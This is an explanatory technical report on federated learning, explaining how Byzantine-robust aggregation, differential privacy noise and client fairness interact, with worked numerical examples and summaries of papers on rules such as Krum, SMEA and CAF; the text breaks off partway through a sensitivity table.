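# How Byzantine robustness, fairness and differential privacy interact in federated learning

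## Federated learning and its three requirements

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, called clients, hold and do not hand over. Each client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a server, which combines them into a shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's and Apple's phone keyboards among the early uses, and drug discovery and medical image analysis among the proposed ones.

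Keeping each client's records local leaves three problems. The server cannot inspect the data behind an update, so a faulty or malicious client can send a harmful one. The updates also reveal something about the records used to compute them. And a model that does well on average may do badly for clients whose data differ from everyone else's. Designers therefore want resistance to bad clients (Byzantine robustness), a provable limit on leakage (differential privacy) and a model that serves all clients or groups tolerably well (fairness). Researchers developed the tools for these mostly in isolation, but the tools all act on the same updates, and each one changes the conditions under which the others work.

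### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the term "federated learning". The server holds the current model w, a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round it picks some of the available clients at random and sends them w. Each chosen client k goes through its own mₖ records in small batches, and after every batch shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. After one or more passes the client sends back its new parameters wₖ. The server then averages, with weights in proportion to the amount of data:

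w ← Σₖ (mₖ / m) · wₖ

Here m is the total number of records the chosen clients hold. If one client has 900 records and the other has 100, the first gets nine tenths of the weight. Since the server knows w, a client can send the difference wₖ − w, called its update, instead of wₖ. If the client takes a single step on all its data at once, the update is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) multiplied by a negative constant, which is why many papers use "gradient" where others use "update".

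McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because all clients in a round start from the same w. The common start also makes their updates comparable, and defences against malicious clients depend on comparing them.

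The number of clients in a federation varies widely. When the clients are phones, according to Avent and colleagues, the server typically selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round from a population of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there are between 2 and 100. Medical federations are at the low end of that range. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, counts two to six institutions in each of the seven healthcare datasets of FLamby, a benchmark that keeps the real division of data between hospitals. The number of clients matters because averaging over more of them reduces the effect of privacy noise, and some defences cannot run with only four hospitals.

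Clients also hold different data. One hospital sees mostly elderly patients and another mostly patients referred with a rare disease, so their gradients point in different directions even though both are honest. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is a number G such that the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most G².

### Clients that may send anything

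A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, whether through malice or error. It could be a saboteur or a hospital with a miscalibrated scanner or mixed-up labels. Analysts assume that at most f of the n clients are Byzantine and that the server does not know which, but they make different assumptions about what the attackers know. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that attackers see every other client's update and the server's rule, and can act together. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can collude and adapt to what the server publishes, but cannot read honest clients' messages.

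The number of Byzantine clients, f, must be limited. If half the clients were Byzantine, they could act exactly like honest clients with different data, and the server could not tell which half was honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, therefore make the standard assumption that fewer than half of the n clients are Byzantine (f < n/2).

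Plain averaging fails long before that point. An attacker who wants the average of n updates to equal some vector U only has to send n·U minus the sum of the other updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can use the same trick against any fixed weighting of the clients. The server therefore needs a robust aggregation rule, one that is not a fixed weighted sum. Five such rules recur in the literature. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed training with the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses the geometric median, and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposed centred clipping. The last column of the table shows each rule's output for five one-number updates, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100, assuming f = 1.

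| Rule | What the server computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The sum of the updates divided by n | 22.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value, separately for each parameter | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the average of the n − 2f values left after dropping the f largest and f smallest | 3.33 |
| Krum | For each update, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours; the output is the update with the lowest sum | 2 |
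| Geometric median | The point whose summed distance to all updates is smallest | 3 |
| Centred clipping | A reference point v, usually the previous result, plus the average of the differences from v after shortening each to length τ at most | 3.2 (with v = 3, τ = 2) |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so their output may combine values from different clients into an update that no client sent. The other three rules use distances between whole updates. Krum outputs one client's update unchanged, so the work of all the others is lost for that round. It scores each update only against its nearest neighbours because two attackers could exploit a score that ran over all the updates. One would send an enormous update to drag the centre of all the updates far away, and the other would send that displaced centre, which would then have the lowest score. Because of this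 restriction, Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 clients, so four hospitals cannot use it against a single attacker, as Malkani points out.

How good is such a rule? One common yardstick appears in *Robust Federated Inference* (2025). A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every group of n − f updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance (the mean squared distance of its members from that average). Since the honest clients form one such group, the definition bounds the damage without anyone having to know who they are. For the trimmed mean the paper gives

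κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

With ten clients, this factor is 0.84 for one attacker and 36 for four. The other factor in the bound, the variance among the honest clients, measures their heterogeneity. If all honest clients sent the same update, the bound would be zero and the rule would return exactly that update. Xiang and colleagues likewise note that a Byzantine client cannot deviate without standing out when honest clients barely differ.

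Experimenters measure robustness by the model's accuracy during an attack. They should also report its clean accuracy, measured with the defence on and no attack, to show how much the defence itself lowers accuracy.

### Limiting what the updates reveal

An update can give away a good deal. McMahan and colleagues offer a simple case: if a model's input is the list of words in a message, the non-zero entries of the gradient identify exactly which words the user typed. Differential privacy limits such leakage by making the released result random, and by bounding how much any one contribution can shift its distribution. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution, and any set S of possible results,

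P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65, so a result that has a 10% chance without Anna's data has at most a 16.5% chance with it (plus δ, a tiny allowance for failure). An observer who sees that result learns little about whether Anna took part. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the upper limit on that result's probability is above 100% and rules out nothing.

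A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. Item-level privacy protects a single record, while user-level privacy protects everything one client holds. Xiang and colleagues argue that item-level privacy is often too weak for federated learning. The records of a specialised hospital resemble one another, so noise that hides any single record can leave their common pattern visible and expose the hospital. The same ε therefore gives a weaker guarantee at item level than at user level. When some clients are Byzantine, the definition also needs adjusting. Xiang and colleagues protect only the honest clients' data and require the privacy inequality to hold whatever strategy the attackers follow.

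The usual mechanism has two steps. Clipping comes first: any update v longer than a bound C shrinks to length C, by the formula v · min(1, C/‖v‖), so that an update of length 5 under a bound of 1 keeps its direction and a fifth of its size. Then comes Gaussian noise, independent for every parameter. Basharat, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, use the textbook variance

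σ² = 2C² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²,

which is valid for one release with ε below 1, where C is the most by which a single contribution can change the released vector. With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation σ is about 9.7. That is almost ten times the largest possible update, and only averaging over many clients can make it bearable. (If D′ replaces a client's data instead of leaving them out, a clipped update can flip to its opposite, the change is 2C, and the noise must double.) Noise on this scale explains why the method suits large populations. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added user-level privacy to federated averaging and, given enough users, lost almost no predictive accuracy. The price was more computation.

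Training also releases a new model in every round, and each release weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest analysis, T rounds that each satisfy ε₀ add up to a total of T·ε₀. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced a tighter method, the moments accountant, under which the total grows only with the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, the total is then about 100 times ε₀, up to constants, instead of 10,000 times. The ε for a single round is therefore a poor guide to the privacy of a whole training run. Allouah and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both criticize earlier attempts to combine privacy with robustness for analyzing privacy only for a single round.

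Either the server or the clients can add the noise. Under central privacy, clients send their updates to a server they trust, which adds noise once after combining them. Under local privacy, each client adds noise before sending, so nobody else sees its true update. Local privacy reduces accuracy much more. If each of 100 clients adds noise of standard deviation σ, their average carries noise of σ/10; if the server adds the same noise once to the sum, the average carries σ/100. Cryptographic methods can recover part of the lost accuracy, but the basic choice depends on whether clients can trust the server, and papers disagree about this even for the same industries. Xiang and colleagues treat the server in healthcare and finance as a trusted intermediary because it is legally accountable. Allouah and colleagues say this assumption may fail in healthcare and finance, and assume an honest-but-curious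 server, one that follows the protocol correctly but tries to infer what it can from the messages it receives. Legal accountability can punish a breach after the fact, which protects clients less than never sending the true update, but relying on it preserves much more accuracy.

### Serving every client

Fairness has several meanings in federated learning, and some papers leave the intended one unstated. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness in credit and reward for contributing from fairness in how well the finished model performs for each participant. This report covers only the second kind, which can be defined for clients or for groups.

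Client-level fairness means similar performance across clients. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across clients, and they mostly measure uniformity by the variance. For example, with four clients, a model with accuracies of 90, 90, 90 and 90% has the same average as a model with 100, 100, 100 and 60%, but the first has a variance of 0 and the second a variance of 300 (in squared percentage points). Many authors instead report the accuracy of the worst-served client, which is 60% for the second model. This figure is easy to understand, but it is also easy to misread when clients have few test examples. The Swiss hospital in Malkani's heart-disease data has 16 test patients, so a single diagnosis changes its accuracy by about six points.

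Group fairness compares demographic groups, regardless of which clients hold their data. Avent and colleagues give differing false-negative rates as an example of a violation. The same gap is often called the equal opportunity difference, which is the difference between two groups' true-positive rates. If a model detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it and 80% of the women, the gap is ten percentage points. Group fairness and fairness across clients do not imply each other. For example, a model can be equally accurate at every hospital in a federation and still miss more sick women than sick men at each one. Group fairness is also harder to check, because the server often does not know which records belong to which group.

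The best-known tool for the client version changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses Fₖ(w), with weights pₖ. Li and colleagues raise each loss to a power:

minimise over w: Σₖ pₖ/(q + 1) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1)

With q = 0 this is ordinary training. As q grows, clients with a high loss dominate the sum, and for very large q only the client with the highest loss counts, which is the older minimax approach to fairness. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the method cut the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average and kept the mean accuracy the same. No single value of q is correct, so they suggest training with several and letting whoever deploys the model choose.

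### Ten clients

Ten equally weighted clients training a one-parameter model are enough to show how these tools conflict. Seven clients hold common data. Each sends an update of +1, and the current model's loss on that client's data is 0.5. Two clients hold unusual but genuine data, for example from patients with a rare form of the disease. Each sends −1, and the model's loss on their data is 2. The tenth client is an attacker that can send any update and report any loss.

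The nine honest updates average 5/9, or about 0.56, which is the result a perfect defence would give. Their mean squared distance from this average is 0.69, so G is about 0.83. With plain averaging, the attacker can set the average to any value. If it sends −15, the ten updates add up to −10 and the model moves by −1, in the opposite direction from the honest average. Fairness reweighting works as its designers intended. An unusual client's loss counts four times as much in the objective as a common client's in ordinary training, and sixteen times as much with q = 1.

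Suppose the attacker sends −1 and reports a loss of 2, just as the two unusual clients do. Any rule that discounts its update for being far from the majority also discounts theirs, and any reweighting that lifts theirs also lifts the attacker's. The server could look at the clients' records to tell them apart, but federated learning is designed to avoid this. Privacy noise also obscures the difference between common and unusual clients. If every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.7, a common client's number falls below an unusual client's 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Allouah and colleagues proved that some degradation of this kind is unavoidable when the server is not trusted.

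In a 2019 survey, Avent and colleagues had already identified most of the interactions between robustness, fairness and privacy. They warned that models tend to discard updates far from the median, although a federation can have a long tail of users whom a defence might mistake for noise. They observed that private training obscures the characteristics of individuals, but fairness often requires knowing who belongs to which group. They also saw that privacy could help robustness, because the clipping and noise that protect privacy limit what a poisoner can achieve. Most earlier work had studied the properties one at a time, and they called a "joint understanding" of systems that are robust, private and fair an important open challenge.

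Progress since then has been slow. In 2025 Basharat and colleagues combined the q-objective, Gaussian noise from every client and a filter on the length of updates. They believed theirs was the first study to treat all three properties in both theory and experiment. Their experiments had 20 clients, four of them Byzantine. In November 2026 Xiang and colleagues still described the combination of just two of the properties, differential privacy and Byzantine resilience, as "largely underexplored".

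## Filtering out attackers when every client adds privacy noise

If clients do not trust the server, each must add its own noise before sending its update. The server then has to limit the damage from attackers when every honest update it receives is noisy. Robust aggregation rules drop, scale down or outvote updates that lie far from the others. Privacy noise pushes honest updates far apart, so an attacker, who does not need to add noise, can send a harmful update that still looks ordinary.

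### A survey with fifty attackers

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) starts with a simple example of the problem, a survey with one yes-or-no question. Suppose each of 1,000 clients holds either +1 or −1, and the server has to estimate the average. To protect its answer, each client sends the true value with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%, which gives ε = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The expected message is a tenth of the true value, so the server multiplies the average message by ten.

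That multiplication applies to the attackers' messages too. If 50 clients send +1 where they would otherwise have sent −1, the estimate rises by 1, which is half of its range. If the same 50 clients lied about their data but randomised their answers like everyone else, the estimate would rise by 0.1. Poisoning the messages therefore does ten times as much harm as poisoning the data, and this factor grows as 1/ε.

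Cheu and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this problem if each client sends a single message and there is no back and forth. Among n clients, f attackers can add an error of order f/(nε), including when the task is to estimate an average gradient. Once the share of attackers reaches the order of ε, no such protocol can guarantee a useful answer. Among other remedies, they suggest verifying that clients randomise as instructed, for example through software that certifies what a device is running. Their theorem does not carry over directly to federated training, where the server queries clients over many rounds, but the same effect appears there in another form.

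### A noise vector 194 times as long as the gradient

Suppose a client clips the gradient of each record in a batch of b records to length C and averages them. Replacing one record then changes the average by at most 2C/b. With this in place of C, the Gaussian formula given earlier puts noise into each parameter with standard deviation

s = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε).

With C = 1, b = 100, ε = 0.5 per step and δ = 0.00001, s is about 0.19, which gives only item-level privacy for a single step. The squares of the noise add up over the parameters, so the noise vector of a model with d parameters has length about s√d. For a million parameters, this length is about 194 and varies by only about 0.1% from client to client, while the gradient it is added to has length at most 1.

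An attacker can therefore send a vector of length 194 in any direction, and neither its length nor its distances from the other updates will distinguish it from an honest update. Independent noise vectors in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two honest updates lie about 194 · √2 = 274 apart, and the attacker's vector is also about 274 from each of them.

Krum does even worse, because it picks the update closest to its neighbours. If an attacker sends a vector of length 50, its distance from every honest update is only about 200, less than the distance between honest updates, so Krum would choose it in every round. An honest update would have moved the model further, but in a random direction that later rounds tend to cancel, whereas the attacker's updates all point the same way and accumulate. The noise also undermines rules that work parameter by parameter, such as the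 median, because a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million parameters is only 0.001 in each, compared with noise of 0.19.

### Do the two guarantees add up?

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is training by small steps on random batches.) They started from the test on which most proofs of robustness relied at the time, the variance-to-norm condition. It compares the spread of the honest updates with the length of the true gradient. Once clients add noise, a rule F passes if

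√(V + d·s²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k_F(n, f).

Here V is the variance from the random choice of batches, d·s² is the variance of the noise, ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient, and k_F(n, f) is a constant that depends on the rule and falls as the share of attackers rises. Among the rules considered, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) has the largest constant, (n − f)/(√8 · f). MDA averages the set of n − f updates whose largest pairwise distance is smallest.

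With 100 clients and ten attackers, the constant for MDA is 3.2, but the left side in the example above is at least 194. To pass the test, the clients would have to raise the batch from 100 records to about 6,100. If they kept the batch at 100, the federation could tolerate only one attacker per 549 clients. Krum and the median need a batch that grows with √(nd), which is 10,000 here before constants. For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that MDA would need a batch of more than 5,000, which they called "clearly impractical", and they concluded that the two guarantees are not compatible in practice.

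They also trained a classifier with only 69 parameters on a phishing dataset, using eleven clients, of which five could attack. With batches of 50, the model withstood either the attack or the noise alone, but MDA protected it noticeably less well when both were present. With batches of 500, it withstood both together, and with batches of 10, the noise alone spoiled the training. They found that larger batches can overcome the conflict between privacy noise and robustness, but with a tradeoff.

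In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) showed that no rule passes the original test once clients add any noise. Near the best model, the true gradient shrinks to zero while the noise keeps its size, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit. They therefore required the test to hold only where the gradient is longer than some threshold η, and proved that training then reaches a model whose gradient is roughly η long. A smaller η needs a smaller model, a weaker privacy guarantee or larger batches. Batch size has little effect on the training guarantee when a designer wants only privacy or only robustness, but it matters when the designer wants both.

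They measured this in 2,295 training runs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 15 clients trained a network of 79,510 parameters. In the harder settings, clients needed batches of 1,000 or more to reach the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. A hospital with 300 patients could not supply a batch of 1,000. With six attackers and the strictest privacy, accuracy stayed below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with 84 to 85% without noise or attackers. The strictest privacy was also less strict than it sounds, because ε = 0.05 applied to each step, and simply adding that up over 300 steps gives 15.

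Models often learned reasonably well although even the relaxed test failed, which Guerraoui and colleagues took as a sign that the test was too pessimistic.

### The error that remains

Allouah and colleagues agreed in 2023, and four of the five had also written the two earlier papers. A note on the follow-up now calls that paper's notion of robustness restrictive and refers readers to the 2023 analysis. The old criterion required the server's result to point in roughly the right direction, in expectation, in every round. The new one requires only that the finished model have a low loss on the honest clients' data.

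This allows noise to cancel between rounds. In their algorithm, clients send a running average of their noisy gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest one. Each round, the new average is β times the previous average plus (1 − β) times the new noisy gradient. With β = 0.99, the noise in this average settles at about a fourteenth of its original length, so the noise length of 194 in the example falls to about 14. A gradient that changes slowly from round to round keeps nearly all of its length.

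They then found the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee, up to constants and logarithms:

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The error is the model's average loss on honest clients' data minus the lowest possible value of that loss. In this formula, m is the number of records each client holds, and ε is the item-level privacy parameter for the whole training run.

The term d/(ε²nm²) comes from privacy alone. One record among m can move a client's average gradient by an amount of order 1/m, so the client needs noise of order 1/(εm) in each of d parameters. Averaging over n clients then divides the squared noise by n. The term (f/n) · G² comes from robustness alone. It grows with the real differences between honest clients, because attackers can imitate those differences.

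The middle term appears only when both attackers and noise are present. It has the same form as the robustness term, with 1/(ε²m²) in place of G², because noise makes honest clients look different even when their data agree. Along any one direction, attackers can hide among these differences just as they can among differences in the data.

Suppose there are 100 clients with 1,000 records each, ten attackers, a million parameters, ε = 1 and G = 0.5. Leaving out constants, the privacy term is 0.01, the interaction term is 0.0000001, and the heterogeneity term is 0.025. For large models, then, the dimension problem that Guerraoui and colleagues had identified comes almost entirely from local noise, rather than from combining that noise with a defence. The privacy term is still large for small federations. With four hospitals of 250 patients each, it is 4. At user level, a client's whole dataset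 counts as one record (m = 1), and the privacy term for the 100 clients rises to 10,000.

Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) found in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* that privacy noise also enlarges the error from defending against attackers when clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server.

### Why no algorithm can do better

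The proof treats three situations and gets one term from each. It uses the simplest learning task, estimating the average of the clients' records.

Suppose first that nobody attacks and that all n clients hold copies of the same dataset. The algorithm then estimates the average of one dataset but queries it n times, which weakens its privacy from ε to about ε√n. Earlier work showed that a private estimate from m records has an error of at least about d/(ε²m²). Replacing ε with ε√n gives the privacy term, about d/(ε²nm²).

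This example has no privacy noise and ten clients, two of them attackers. Eight clients each report an average of 0, and the other two each report 1. If the two reporting 1 are the attackers, the honest average is 0, but if the attackers are among the eight reporting 0, it is 2/8, or 0.25. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any estimate it gives is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Scaling this argument up gives the heterogeneity term.

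For the case with both attackers and privacy, Allouah and colleagues give one client the real dataset, f clients a dataset of all −1s, and the other n − f − 1 clients a dataset of all +1s. Any n − f of these clients might be the honest ones, so a robust algorithm has to come close to the average of every group of that size. In this construction, its output must also approximate the average of the real dataset, with an error at most (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's overall error. Only one client holds that dataset, so no other client's noise averages out with its own. A private estimate from m records cannot have a squared error much below 1/(ε²m²), and dividing this bound by (n − f)/(f + 1) gives the interaction term.

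The proof requires a very small ε, at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))). For 100 clients with 1,000 records each, this is 0.0067, far stricter than the values people use in practice. Only the privacy term needs this condition, because the copying argument fails unless ε√n is small. The interaction term just requires ε below 1 and a small δ. Allouah and colleagues add that a different proof technique would remove the condition but give a slightly looser bound, so it is probably a limit of the proof rather than of the result. A more serious restriction is that the algorithm that attains the bound does so for strongly convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and neural network losses are not.

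### Looking along one direction at a time

The interaction term is small only if the server uses a suitable aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues designed one called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA. For every possible group of n − f updates, SMEA computes the covariance matrix, which records how the updates vary around their mean. It then finds that matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along the direction in which the updates differ most. SMEA outputs the average of the group with the smallest such eigenvalue. If the updates are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100 and f = 1, there is only one direction, so SMEA picks the group of four with the smallest variance, which is 1, 2, 3 and 5, and returns 2.75.

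The largest eigenvalue matters because noise spreads over many directions, while an attack has to shift the result in one. In the example with 100 clients and ten attackers, the 90 honest noise vectors each have length 194. They can differ from their mean in only 89 directions, and the noise spreads almost evenly over these, so the standard deviation along each is about 20. The guarantee for SMEA depends on this standard deviation and allows attackers to shift the result by at most about 15 in one round without momentum, which is less than the noise of about 20 in the honest average. The guarantee for the trimmed mean depends on the total variance over all directions and allows a shift of almost 180.

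The median, the trimmed mean and other rules whose guarantees depend on the total variance multiply the interaction term in the error formula by d. In the example, this raises the term from 0.0000001 to 0.1, ten times the privacy term. The coefficient in SMEA's guarantee is of order f/n with no factor d, which matches the lower bound. With SMEA, the server needs to know f in advance, but not how much honest updates vary.

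SMEA's weakness is the number of groups. With seven clients and one attacker there are seven, but with 100 clients and ten attackers there are about 17 trillion, and for each one the server has to find an eigenvalue at a cost that can grow as d³. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, replaced the search with a filter called CAF (covariance bound-agnostic filter), which lowers the weight of suspicious updates step by step:

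1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction along which the weighted updates vary most. If the variance along it is the smallest so far, store this mean.
3. Measure how far each update lies from the mean along that direction, and square it. Reduce each weight in proportion, so that the most extreme update drops to 0.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, then return the stored mean.

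For updates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100, the first mean is 22.2 and the variance is 1,515. The weight of 100 drops to 0, while the others keep weights between 0.92 and 0.96. The second mean is 2.76, with a variance of 2.2. In the next pass, the weight of 5 drops to 0 and the total weight falls below 3, so CAF returns 2.76. The plain average of 1, 2, 3 and 5 is 2.75.

CAF needs about 2f passes, and with a standard shortcut for finding the direction, it takes on the order of f·n·d·log d operations. For 100 clients (n), ten attackers (f) and a million parameters (d), that is 10 to 20 billion operations, ignoring constant factors. But its guarantee is one and a half times looser than SMEA's.

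The experiments in the CAF paper support the theory. Ten honest clients and five attackers trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits, with item-level ε = 13.7 and the lighter noise that a trusted server allows. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers. The best of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached just above 50%. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST under that attack but fell well behind when attackers reversed the sign of their updates. These are small image tasks with a lenient ε, but the gap between the rules is large.

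### More noise, then less error on new data

All the bounds so far concern the loss on the clients' training records. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (July 2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues studied the generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. They proved that, with attackers and SMEA, this gap first widens in proportion to the noise and narrows only after the noise passes a threshold. Noise is usually expected to narrow the gap, because a private model depends little on any one record and so does about as well on records it has never seen.

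The reason is that attackers can act on information about one record. In the proof, the attackers read everything the honest clients send. They behave inconspicuously for some rounds while collecting these messages, then carry out a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether a particular record is in the training data. If the test is positive, they start sending a harmful vector that SMEA will accept, so the finished model depends heavily on that record.

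The damage is the harm the vector can do multiplied by the chance that the membership test succeeds. The harm grows with the noise, because SMEA tolerates any vector that stays within the spread of the honest noisy updates. Under light noise, the test still succeeds often enough that adding noise increases the damage, but under heavy noise the chance of success falls faster than the harm rises, so the damage shrinks.

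The threshold is a noise level of about C√T/m, where T is the number of training steps. With C = 1, 400 steps and 200 records per client, this is 0.1. The threshold corresponds to an ε of order √ln(1/δ), or 3.4 for δ = 0.00001, up to a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy budgets usually fall on the weak-privacy side of the threshold, where more noise widens the gap.

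They tested this with logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Because SMEA is so slow, they used only seven clients, usually with one attacker. The gap rose and then fell as the noise increased over a 256-fold range. On CIFAR-10, which lies outside the theory's assumptions, the pattern was similar but harder to interpret.

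A small gap does not mean the model is good, though, because with enough noise the model learns nothing and does equally badly on old and new data. The error from the trilemma also keeps growing with the noise. The result assumes that attackers can read honest clients' messages. If encryption hides the messages, the attackers have to run their test on the published models alone, which is harder.

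### Gradients with no upper limit

The proofs by Allouah and colleagues assume that no record's gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C, so clipping changes nothing and can be left out of the analysis. This assumption fails even for a quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. In practice, clipping does shorten gradients, which distorts the direction of training in ways the proofs do not cover.

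In March 2026, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues dropped the assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, using an algorithm called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and a record of what it has already passed on to the server. It clips only the difference between the two, adds noise and sends the result. The server adds a small fraction of each message to its own copy of that client's record, which reduces the noise, and then applies a robust rule to the copies.

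Suppose a client's gradient stays at 10 and the clipping bound is 1. With ordinary clipping, the server receives 1 in every round. If the client instead sends the clipped difference between its gradient and the server's copy, and the server adds it in full, the copy goes 1, 2, 3 and reaches 10 after ten rounds, ignoring noise. Because clipping only delays the information, the proof doesn't need to assume that the gradient is bounded. It assumes only that the gradient changes smoothly with the model and that batch noise has no heavy tails.

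The guarantee again has one part for privacy, one for attackers and one for their interaction. The interaction part is proportional to √(f/n) · √d/ε, so it again depends on the dimension d. This is because the guarantee is meant to hold for any rule that satisfies the looser definition of robustness, which is based on total variance, and the noise adds to that variance in every parameter. For n = 100 and f = 10, leaving out the rule's own constant, the interaction part is three times as large as the privacy part. The guarantee also does not improve with more records per client, because each client clips its whole message at once and the noise stays the same however many records the client has.

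In tests on MNIST with 20 honest clients and ε between 3 and 23, the new algorithm matched or beat both the 2023 algorithm by Allouah and colleagues and a simpler clipping method. In one crude but effective attack, each attacker sent the honest clients' average multiplied by −10. Islamov and colleagues tuned the learning rate and clipping bound separately for each method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though MNIST is an easy dataset.

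### Sending only signs

Another approach prevents attackers from choosing the length of their updates. In *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (Zhu and Ling, 2022), every client keeps its own local model and, for each parameter, sends the server only the sign of the difference between the shared model and its own. The server moves the parameter by a fixed small amount per client in the direction of the sign. An attacker can choose either sign, but its message moves the parameter exactly as far as an honest client's would.

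For privacy, each client flips every sign with probability 1 − γ before sending. (In another variant it adds Gaussian noise before taking the sign.) The remaining error is then of order

λ² · [f² + (1 − γ)²(r² + r)],

where r is the number of honest clients and λ sets the size of the steps. Attackers and privacy contribute separate amounts that simply add up, with no product of the two. Zhu and Ling describe the two influences as decoupled. On MNIST with three attackers and on CIFAR-10 with two, their method did about as well as the same method without privacy. It kept working when clients held different data, where the geometric median failed or nearly failed.

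There are reasons to be cautious about this separation. The privacy guarantee, ε = ln(γ/(1 − γ)), is 0.2 for γ = 0.55, but it covers only one sign in one round. The CIFAR-10 network has about 368,000 parameters, and a single record can change many signs in a client's message. If it changes 1,000 of them, independent flips with ε = 0.2 each give a total ε of 200.

The flipping also makes attackers stronger, as it did in the survey. With γ = 0.55, an honest client's net push is again a tenth of a full step, while an attacker does not flip and pushes a full step every time. Suppose there are 27 honest clients, who all agree about a parameter, and three attackers, who push the other way. The honest clients' combined push averages 2.7 steps and the attackers' is 3, so the parameter moves the wrong way. With γ = 0.8 (ε = 1.39), the honest clients' push averages 16.2 steps, which outweighs the attackers'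 3. One attack that Zhu and Ling tested could not expose this weakness, because the attackers send enormous random numbers, which turn into random signs that mostly cancel.

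## Changing who adds the noise

Attackers can hide in privacy noise only if the noise is added before the server looks for them. Clients who trust the server can send their updates without noise, so honest updates differ only because the clients' data and batches differ. The server then applies a robust rule to these updates and adds noise once, to the result it publishes. But some robust rules need far more noise than a plain average, because a single client can change their output much more.

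### How far one client can move the result

The noise has to hide the largest change that one contribution can cause in the published result, called the sensitivity of the rule. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) gives the example of the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, one of which may change by 1. If the 5 becomes a 4, the average falls by 0.2 and the median by 1. With a hundred values, the average could move by only 0.01, but the median could still move by 1.

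When every update has length at most C, a client can change its update by at most 2C, which happens when an update of length C flips to its opposite. Suppose five clients train one parameter, with C = 1 and f = 1. Three send 1 and two send −1, and then one of the three switches to −1.

| Rule | Before | After | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2C/n |
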